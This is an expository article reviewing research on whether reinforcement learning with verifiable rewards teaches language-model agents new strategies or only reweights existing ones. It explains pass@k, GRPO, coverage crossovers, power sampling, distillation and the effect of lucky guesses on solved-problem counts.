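# Does Reinforcement Learning Teach Language-Model Agents New Strategies or Reweight Old Ones?

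## What would count as a new strategy, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries and making higher-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. OpenAI's o1 was among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, the first model with openly available weights to match or beat o1. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models as agents, which search, run code and use other tools over many steps.

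Researchers agree that reinforcement learning raises scores but disagree about where the gain comes from. Suppose a model's accuracy on a set of tasks rises from 30 to 60 percent. It may have learned to solve tasks that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that the two cases call for different investments. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, effort should go into better training algorithms and better exploration. If it only adds reliability, pretraining limits what the model can do, and effort should go there. Telling the cases apart requires a definition of "new" and a way of counting, both of which are harder to settle than they seem.

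### A model is a distribution over outputs

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. A model therefore assigns each prompt a distribution over responses rather than a single stored answer. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) writes this distribution as π(y | x), where π is the model, x is the prompt and y is the response. If the model is given the same hard question a hundred times, perhaps three of its responses will be right.

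Training changes this distribution. A *base model* has been pretrained but not tuned further. The *starting model* is the checkpoint from which a reinforcement learning run begins, which may be a base model or one that has already had some instruction tuning.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes answering an ordinary question as a single-step decision problem, in which the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one response. An agent takes many steps, sees only part of its environment, and can either write text or take an action that gathers information or changes the environment.

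Zhai and colleagues use the example of a question asking for the nationality of a certain film's director. Their agent has one tool, which searches a small collection of paragraphs. At the start, the agent's state contains only the question. Its first action is to search for the film, and the observation it receives is a paragraph naming the director. The state now contains the question, the first search and that paragraph. The agent then searches for the director's name, reads a second paragraph, and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with a stored one, ignoring capitalization and other minor differences, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The complete record of actions and observations is called a *trajectory*, or rollout.

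The agent cannot write the second query until the first result arrives, unless it remembers or guesses the director. Experiments on agents therefore vary the *interaction budget* T, the number of turns allowed per attempt, as well as the number of attempts. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that skips both searches and guesses "French" earns the full 1 if the director is French.

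### Rewards that a program can check

Training with this kind of reward is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A program V checks the output and returns a reward r = V(x, y) of 1 or 0. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs unit tests. Training aims to maximize the average reward for the model's own responses to the training prompts.

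A common algorithm for doing so is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. For each prompt the current model makes a group of G attempts, and the program scores them all. Each attempt i then gets an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group, so the advantage is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as comparing multiple answers to a single question.

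If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a rarer success more strongly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm reinforces nothing. The algorithm can reinforce only attempts the model has just produced. Many people therefore suspect that RLVR can only reweight what the model can already do, but this doesn't settle the question, because the model producing the attempts changes during training.

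### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual accuracy score is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A higher *pass@1* could reflect a new ability or better reliability, so researchers on both sides of the debate rely on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

The measure became popular with Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems. With one attempt per problem Codex solved 28.8 percent of them. With 100 attempts it solved 70.2 percent. If a single attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

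pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Codex had a 0.5 percent chance per attempt of solving one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print. A user who tried it once would conclude that Codex can't solve it, but the chance of at least one success is 39 percent in 100 attempts and above 99 percent in 1,000.

In practice nobody knows p. One could run k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result would jump about from one run to the next. One could also measure the success rate and put it into the formula above. That estimate is biased: because the curve flattens as p grows, errors in the measured rate pull the answer down on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and ask what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains a success:

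pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The numerator counts the sets that contain only failures, and the denominator counts all sets.

Suppose an agent makes n = 64 attempts at the film question and c = 2 succeed. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 62/64, or about 0.03. For k = 16 it simplifies to 1 − (48 × 47)/(64 × 63), or about 0.44, so an agent that fails about 97% of its attempts at this task still succeeds at least once in nearly half of all batches of sixteen. The biased shortcut would give 0.40 for k = 16.

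According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), such figures can be trusted only if the attempts are independent draws from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k. Agents' attempts can easily fail to be independent. If the second attempt can read a file that the first left behind, the calculation no longer applies.

For a single task, pass@k adds no information to pass@1. Across a set of tasks it does, because, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes, the overall curve is an average of many different ones. For example, one model might solve the first of two tasks half the time and the second never, while another solves each task a quarter of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.25, but with 16 attempts per task, the first model's pass@k is 0.50 and the second's is 0.99. These figures measure the models' *coverage*, the share of tasks that a model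 solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model gets when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks its best attempt. Users seldom have such an oracle, so pass@k shouldn't be read as a measure of usefulness. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find the boundary of what a model can solve, and a generous test is right for that purpose.

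The dispute is over whether training produces *sharpening* or *expansion*. Sharpening moves probability onto behaviors the model already had, so pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. Expansion means that the trained model solves tasks that its starting model fails to solve in the same number of attempts, or in a much larger number. Yue and colleagues framed the current debate by reporting that base models overtake their trained versions in pass@k as k grows. The number of attempts at which this happens is called the *crossover*.

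### Three things "new" can mean

The phrase "tasks that the starting model fails" is ambiguous unless we say how many attempts the model gets. That number depends on what "new" means, and people in this debate have used the word in at least three ways.

On the strictest reading, a strategy is new if the starting model could never have produced it. Such a strategy would lie outside the model's *support*, the set of all outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Almost no output lies outside this set, because a language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a positive probability, and multiplying positive probabilities gives a positive result. Every finite response the generation rules permit therefore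 has some positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) spell out in *The Invisible Leash?*. This means that even a very poor base model already has a flawless solution to any task in its support.

Many experiments are exceptions because they sample only from the likeliest tokens. Yue and colleagues, for instance, keep the smallest group of tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability at each step and give all others a probability of zero. But these zeros come from the sampling settings and disappear when someone changes them, so they don't support the strict reading. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base agent cannot solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition would make expansion nearly impossible for a softmax model. In practice, they count problems that the base agent didn't solve in 64 attempts. This is a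 sensible measure, but it supports a much weaker claim.

Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct path if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random picking produces one particular 100-token solution about once in 10^470 tries.

This suggests a second reading, in which a strategy is new if the starting model would not produce it in any feasible number of attempts. Wu and colleagues make this precise by choosing a small threshold ε and calling a question accessible if the model's chance of success on it exceeds ε. If the chance of success on each attempt is s, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n, so a solution with probability far below 1/n will usually not appear. Training can make such a solution common without changing the support, the set of solutions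 with nonzero probability.

On this reading, whether something counts as "new" depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 4.6 percent. Zero in 8,192 lower that limit to about 0.04 percent. A task can therefore count as new at 64 attempts but not at 8,192. The result also depends on sampling settings. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how widely samples spread over less likely tokens, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Yue and colleagues regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. There is no principled cutoff for the number of attempts, but the extreme cases are clear. It is pedantic to insist that a model "could already do it" if training raised the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, but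 it is an exaggeration to call a rise from one in ten to one in two a new ability.

A strategy can also be new as a combination of familiar parts. An agent may know how to look up a film and how to look up a person, yet rarely feed the result of one search into the next. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems built to test generalization, borrow a scheme from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden that places such combinations between two other kinds of novelty:

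- *Exploratory*: the same method on a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
- *Compositional*: skills learned separately and now needed together, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after practice with whole numbers and with polynomial roots.
- *Transformative*: a change of approach, such as counting too many cases and subtracting the bad ones where the training problems called for listing cases one by one.

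Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead separate strategy *selection*, in which a model learns through training to use the most suitable of its existing methods for each problem, from strategy *improvement*, in which a method itself gets better. They count chaining several steps together as improvement, so an agent that learns to connect its two searches has improved by their definition, whether or not the result is called a new strategy.

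Combination and feasible reach are easy to confuse because a combination of common parts can itself be very rare. If a solution needs five moves in a row and the model makes each with probability one in ten, it produces the full solution once in 100,000 attempts on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the gains they observe may arise this way, as reward makes the model more reliable at using half-reliable skills together. Pass@k would register such a gain, but showing that the parts were old requires reading the trajectories or controlling what the model knew beforehand. The current dispute is about feasible reach and combination, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from using evidence about one to answer a question about the other.

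### Why anyone expected discovery

The hope that reinforcement learning would produce new strategies comes from games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, reached superhuman strength through self-play, without learning from human games. Programs for Atari video games also found strategies that nobody had shown them. When language models trained by reward began to write longer solutions and to stop and reconsider, they naturally looked like another case of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, given the right incentives, the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", and singles out an "aha moment" in training when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reflections.

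AlphaGo Zero also gives a strong reason to drop the strict definition, which counts a strategy as new only if it had zero probability before training. The same reason applies to language models. An untrained Go network with a softmax output gives every legal move some probability, so every game AlphaGo Zero went on to play was already in its support. Under the strict definition, it therefore discovered no new strategies, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

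The comparison with AlphaGo Zero breaks down because AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, while a language model is first pretrained on human text. Yue and colleagues stress two differences. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program does, so training from scratch would almost never produce an output that earns a reward. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely. But it also keeps most attempts close to what the model learned from text, so a strategy that pretraining makes very improbable may never appear among the attempts that training rewards.

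## Why do base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts?

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue and colleagues, who tested models before and after RLVR on the same problems and allowed each up to 1,024 attempts. The base models usually overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used trained models that other groups had released. Most came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. The training problems came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. Each trained model differs from its base model only in having undergone reinforcement learning, so any real difference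 between them must come from that training. For programming and for questions about images, the starting models had already had instruction tuning, because reinforcement learning on base models tends to be unstable on those tasks.

The mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, the thirty problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, could write up to 16,384 tokens, and sampled at temperature 0.6 with the 95 percent cutoff on unlikely tokens. The prompt contained no worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, because they often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses without examples. The models made 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, another small contest set.

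On Minerva, a benchmark of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two other trained models known for high AIME24 scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that test but also fell behind as k grew. The curves for programming and image questions had the same shape.

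These models are small by the standards of leading laboratories, so Yue and colleagues also tested Magistral-Medium, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. The French company Mistral had trained it from an earlier Mistral model using only reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, Magistral-Medium solved about seven more AIME24 problems than its starting model. This lead shrank steadily as k grew, but Yue and colleagues do not report that the starting model overtook it.

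### Coverage over the course of training

Yue and colleagues ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B to see when during training the coverage disappears, since comparing finished models doesn't show this. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested on 821 other Omni-MATH problems. To test on different material, they used MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. All scores are percentages.

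| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

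On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled, from 9.9 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3. Coverage fell even on the problems the model practiced, where any solutions added by training should have appeared first.

But most of the drop in pass@256 came late in the run. During the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. With 256 problems in each step, the full run passed through its 2,000 training problems about 58 times. Much of the lost coverage may therefore come from training too long on too few problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues for this explanation. It also reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training while others stopped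 being solvable, so pass@256 can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

The crossings also need a statistical test. Values of pass@k at neighboring k come from the same attempts, so two curves can cross by chance and then stay crossed over a long range of k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) counts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Yang applied this test to nine public checkpoints, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a pool of 1,000 problems. One checkpoint narrowly passed, but none did after Yang corrected for running several tests.

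The effect did appear in experiments with more statistical power. Yang trained four GRPO variants from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. On a separate set of 1,060 competition problems, there was statistical support for base models overtaking two public models with 1.5 billion parameters, but not for a loss in two with 7 billion. Base models do sometimes overtake their trained versions, but many of the published curves are weak evidence of it, and it may not happen with every model.

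### How a more accurate model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it solves seven of them with probability 0.9 and the other three never. The two curves are

base pass@k = 1 − 0.9^k

trained pass@k = 0.7 × (1 − 0.1^k)

With one attempt, the base model scores 0.10 and the trained model 0.63. The trained model nearly reaches its ceiling of 0.70 by the third attempt, because it either solves a problem almost at once or never does. The base model keeps improving, scoring 0.69 with 11 attempts and overtaking the trained model with 12, when it scores 0.72. With 64 attempts, it solves nearly all ten problems.

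The crossover comes entirely from the three problems that the trained model never solves. GRPO can make a model stop solving such problems without ever penalizing a correct solution to them. When each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains no success 43 percent of the time, and that group then provides no training signal. Meanwhile, successes on the other seven problems keep changing the model. If they favor an approach that fails on these three, the model solves the three less often, more groups contain no success, and the three problems may eventually stop contributing to training.

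A crossover doesn't show whether the trained model can no longer solve the three problems or just solves them rarely. If the trained model kept a 1 percent chance of solving each of them, the curves would still cross, at k = 13, but with 500 attempts it would solve nearly all ten problems. Only very large numbers of attempts can distinguish these cases, which is why Yang's measurements up to k = 4,096 are useful.

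Yang also found that training can have very different effects on equally difficult problems. One starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang studied, training improved results on hard problems on average. But of the problems the starting model could solve, the trained model never solved 2 to 3 percent, and these caused the loss at large k.

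On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its solution but usually gave the same wrong answer each time, often the starting model's most common mistake. Yang then gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution and asked it to continue, but it still failed on most of the problems. This suggests that training had reinforced a mistaken line of reasoning throughout the solution, not just in the first few steps.

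### Did the base model already have the trained model's solutions?

Two models with equal coverage could be solving different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On MATH500, with 128 attempts per problem, only the base model solved 3.6 percent of the problems, and only the trained model solved another 1.0 percent. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

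The problems the trained model solves are thus nearly a subset of those the base model solves. On their website, Yue and colleagues write that if the base model can't solve a problem, the trained model can't either. Their figures contain a few exceptions, including five MATH500 problems. Some of these might disappear if the base model had more attempts. The developers of another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, had reported four AIME24 problems that it solved but its starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, it solved three within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120.

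That last case counts as sharpening if the base model gets 5,120 attempts and as expansion if it gets only 64. A training run that draws eight or sixteen attempts at a time would usually miss a success that rare.

The choice of benchmark also limits what such comparisons can show. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) reports that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. In the Omni-MATH experiment, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2 percent of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which left only about 19 problems where a trained model could improve on it. The held-out Omni-MATH problems are more informative because the base model failed about 31 percent of them, and total coverage fell on those problems too.

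A small practitioner's test gave a similar result on a newer model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of training. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the starting model had missed. Verma calls Qwen3-14B the base, but it already had an extended reasoning mode, so it was not purely pretrained. The one-problem difference could easily reverse in a second run. The ten unsolved problems are better evidence, although they concern only one training recipe, and Verma notes that longer recipes such as ProRL were not tested. Even so, Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of the result.

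Solving the same problems does not require solving them in the same way. To compare the solutions themselves, Yue and colleagues used *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a model finds a text. For a response of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | everything before it))

Yue and colleagues generated 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME24 problems, then computed the perplexity of each response under the base model. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the low range of the base model's own, so they were among the most typical texts for the base model. In a separate analysis, the perplexity of the trained model's responses fell further as training went on, as expected from sharpening.

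Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity can miss a rare step because it is an average over the whole response. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that step raises the response's perplexity by only about 1.4 percent. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model and still contain a step that the model would almost never produce. The test does show that training had not taught the model to write in an unfamiliar style, but it can't rule out a few new decisions inside familiar text.

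Verma examined individual tokens instead. He had Qwen3-14B write 2,048 tokens of mathematics and compared the probability of each token before and after training. About half of the total change was in the 5 percent of tokens where the starting model was least certain. Training seems to have changed probabilities mainly where several continuations were already plausible. But the starting model wrote the text, so the test could not reveal steps that only the trained model takes.

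### Could something other than sharpening explain the result?

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5 percent. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME24, they first removed the problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, but these small samples don't clearly show that guessing helped the base model more.

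Trained models may also fall behind because their attempts are less varied, which makes them less likely to include a success. Reinforcement learning usually lowers a model's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's (from 0.6 to about 0.9 on AMC23). The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. This is consistent with Yang's finding of repeated wrong answers, because a higher temperature makes every token a little more random but may not bring back a whole line of reasoning that training has suppressed.

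Too little exploration during training could also be a cause. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains a success about 8 percent of the time, and a group of 32 about 28 percent. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k at large k improved a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They could run only 220 steps at this size, and pass@1 had not yet leveled off, so the experiment doesn't show what effect much larger groups would have.

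They also added a *KL penalty*, which lowers the training objective as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In their test, the penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although it might be expected to protect coverage. They tried only one penalty strength, so this is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, but it does not support the idea that the crossover happens because training usually omits the penalty.

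Finally, GRPO might be a bad algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared it with PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. All six learn from the model's own attempts and differ mainly in how they turn rewards into updates. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8 to 28.1 percent. Their pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for the base model, and PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These figures support the claim that none of these common algorithms expanded coverage by much, but not the stronger claim that reinforcement learning always shrinks it.

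The same comparison shows how much room is left for sharpening. Yue and colleagues define the *sampling efficiency gap* as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A perfect sharpener would bring it to zero by solving on the first attempt everything the base model solves in 256. On the held-out problems, the gap was 41 to 45 points for the six algorithms. Reinforcement learning could therefore still greatly improve first-attempt accuracy without solving any problem that the base model can't solve in 256 attempts.

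### Better sampling in place of training

If training mainly sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give much of the gain. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training or reward. A base model gives each complete response y a probability p(y). They sampled responses in proportion to p(y)^α with α = 4, which makes likely responses much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

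This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, which has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same response, or with step B, which has probability 0.6 and leads to three different responses, each with an overall probability of 0.2. Sharpening the token choice gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.6^4, so the model begins with B about 84 percent of the time. Sharpening whole responses gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2^4, so the model begins with A about 84 percent of the time. Karan and Du's method favors steps that lead to one very likely continuation over steps that lead to many unlikely ones.

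Nobody can compute p(y)^α for every possible response, so the method uses a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the base model, but sometimes keeps the other so that the results follow the intended distribution. After ten rounds, the model writes the next block.

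They compared the results with a GRPO model trained on MATH problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages correct with a single final response were:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

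GRPO raised the MATH500 score by 28.9 points. Lowering the temperature alone produced about two thirds of that gain, and Karan and Du's method produced 87 percent. Their method beat GRPO on HumanEval, though that comparison is less fair because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. As k grew, their method stayed above GRPO on MATH500 and eventually matched the base model's coverage, so it raised single-attempt accuracy without the usual loss of coverage.

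This is some of the best evidence for sharpening because it doesn't depend on finding one success among hundreds of attempts. The method uses only the base model's own probabilities and never checks an answer, so those probabilities must already considerably favor correct solutions over incorrect ones. However, it generates about nine times as many tokens per response as ordinary sampling, while a trained model gives its better answers without the extra tokens. The result also covers only fairly modest GRPO runs on small models, so it can't show that larger training efforts would be equally easy to replace.

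### Why distillation gave a different result

In *distillation*, a model trains on text written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from R1. They compared it with the original base model and with Oat-Zero, a version of the same base trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's at every k they tested.

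RLVR can reinforce only the model's own attempts. In distillation, a teacher supplies the solution, and training raises the probability of every token in it, however unlikely the student was to choose that token. The student can therefore learn a step from a single written example, even if it would take that step only once in a million attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise distinguishes distillation and search, which can change which trajectories are available, from ordinary RLVR, which mostly reweights the model's own.

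The distillation result also shows that pass@k at large k can rise when a model learns something new, so further training does not always lower it. Similarly, in Yang's controlled experiments, a model trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning stayed significantly ahead of the base at every k up to 4,096, while the four GRPO versions fell behind.

Reinforcement learning had some part in the distilled model's gains, because it had shaped the solutions written by R1, a far larger model. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can acquire broader coverage from another model's solutions, but not how much of R1's own ability came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

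### What Yue and colleagues leave open

The paper makes some sweeping claims, for instance that a trained model's reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Yue and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. On their website, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base, and they allow that larger models and more training data might change the outcome. In a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, they limited the conclusion to "current RLVR in the open-source community".

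They also accept that reinforcement learning could expand what a model can solve if training is large enough to find rare successes. As a rough guide, if the base model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, they think reinforcement learning might discover it with millions of samples. If the chance is one in ten billion or less, they consider that extremely unlikely.

More computing power is one way to find new strategies, and Yue and colleagues call it a critical open question whether their result would hold for reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. They also suggest training on a wider range of problems, building new attempts out of earlier ones, or rewarding useful intermediate steps so that a model learns something before its first full success.

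Yue and colleagues' other main suggestion is to let the model interact with an environment over many turns. In all their experiments, the model wrote one response and received one score, with no chance to revise its work based on the result. For an agent, the environment can supply a step that the model would be unlikely to generate on its own, as the first search in the film question supplies the director's name. They expect that such experience could let a model learn things outside its pretraining, but they did not test any agents.

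## How far can counts of solved problems be trusted?

The case for sharpening depends on the inference that a base model can solve a problem if any of its several hundred attempts gives the correct final answer. Critics raise four objections, not all of which support the same side: the answer may be lucky, the trained model may solve fewer problems only because it repeats itself, the test problems may have leaked into pretraining, and a handful of problems may decide the result.

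### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer at least once on about 64 percent of the problems. The base Qwen2.5-7B model solved 77 percent of AIME24 with the same number of attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* argues that on problems with numerical answers, pass@k at large k mostly reflects lucky guesses. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. A model that guesses scores lower as τ rises, but so does a model that reasons soundly only once in 500 attempts. The dispute is about whether base models have such rare sound solutions, and Cover@τ at high τ would miss them.

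Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, try to count rare solutions without counting correct answers reached by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct.

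Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checks each solution for soundness three times. Wen and colleagues report results for requiring one, two, and all three checks to approve a solution. They also read solutions themselves for problems where the base model had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning.

One of these problems concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model concluded that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other. This is true of every rhombus, so the step is invalid, but the calculation that followed gave the correct answer, 480.

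Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on the stricter count the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

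The accuracy of these curves depends on the judge, whose mistakes also accumulate at large k. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 20 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 5 percent of flawed solutions. The chance that it approves at least one of the 20 is 64 percent. Requiring three approvals would nearly eliminate this problem if the errors were independent, but a model that rereads the same solution will probably miss the same flaw. The judge can also be too strict. Its instructions list missing steps as a fault, which may lower base models' scores if they write shorter solutions. In one MATH-500 example from Wen and colleagues, the base model found the maximum of a fraction by trying a single point, and the judge rejected the solution because it didn't prove that no other point was better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their result could also mean that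 training taught the model to write solutions in which this particular judge finds no errors.

Yue and colleagues, however, checked a smaller base model's rare successes by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of them. Before checking AIME24, they had removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. Luck inflates the AIME curves, but it probably doesn't explain every case where the base model overtakes the trained one.

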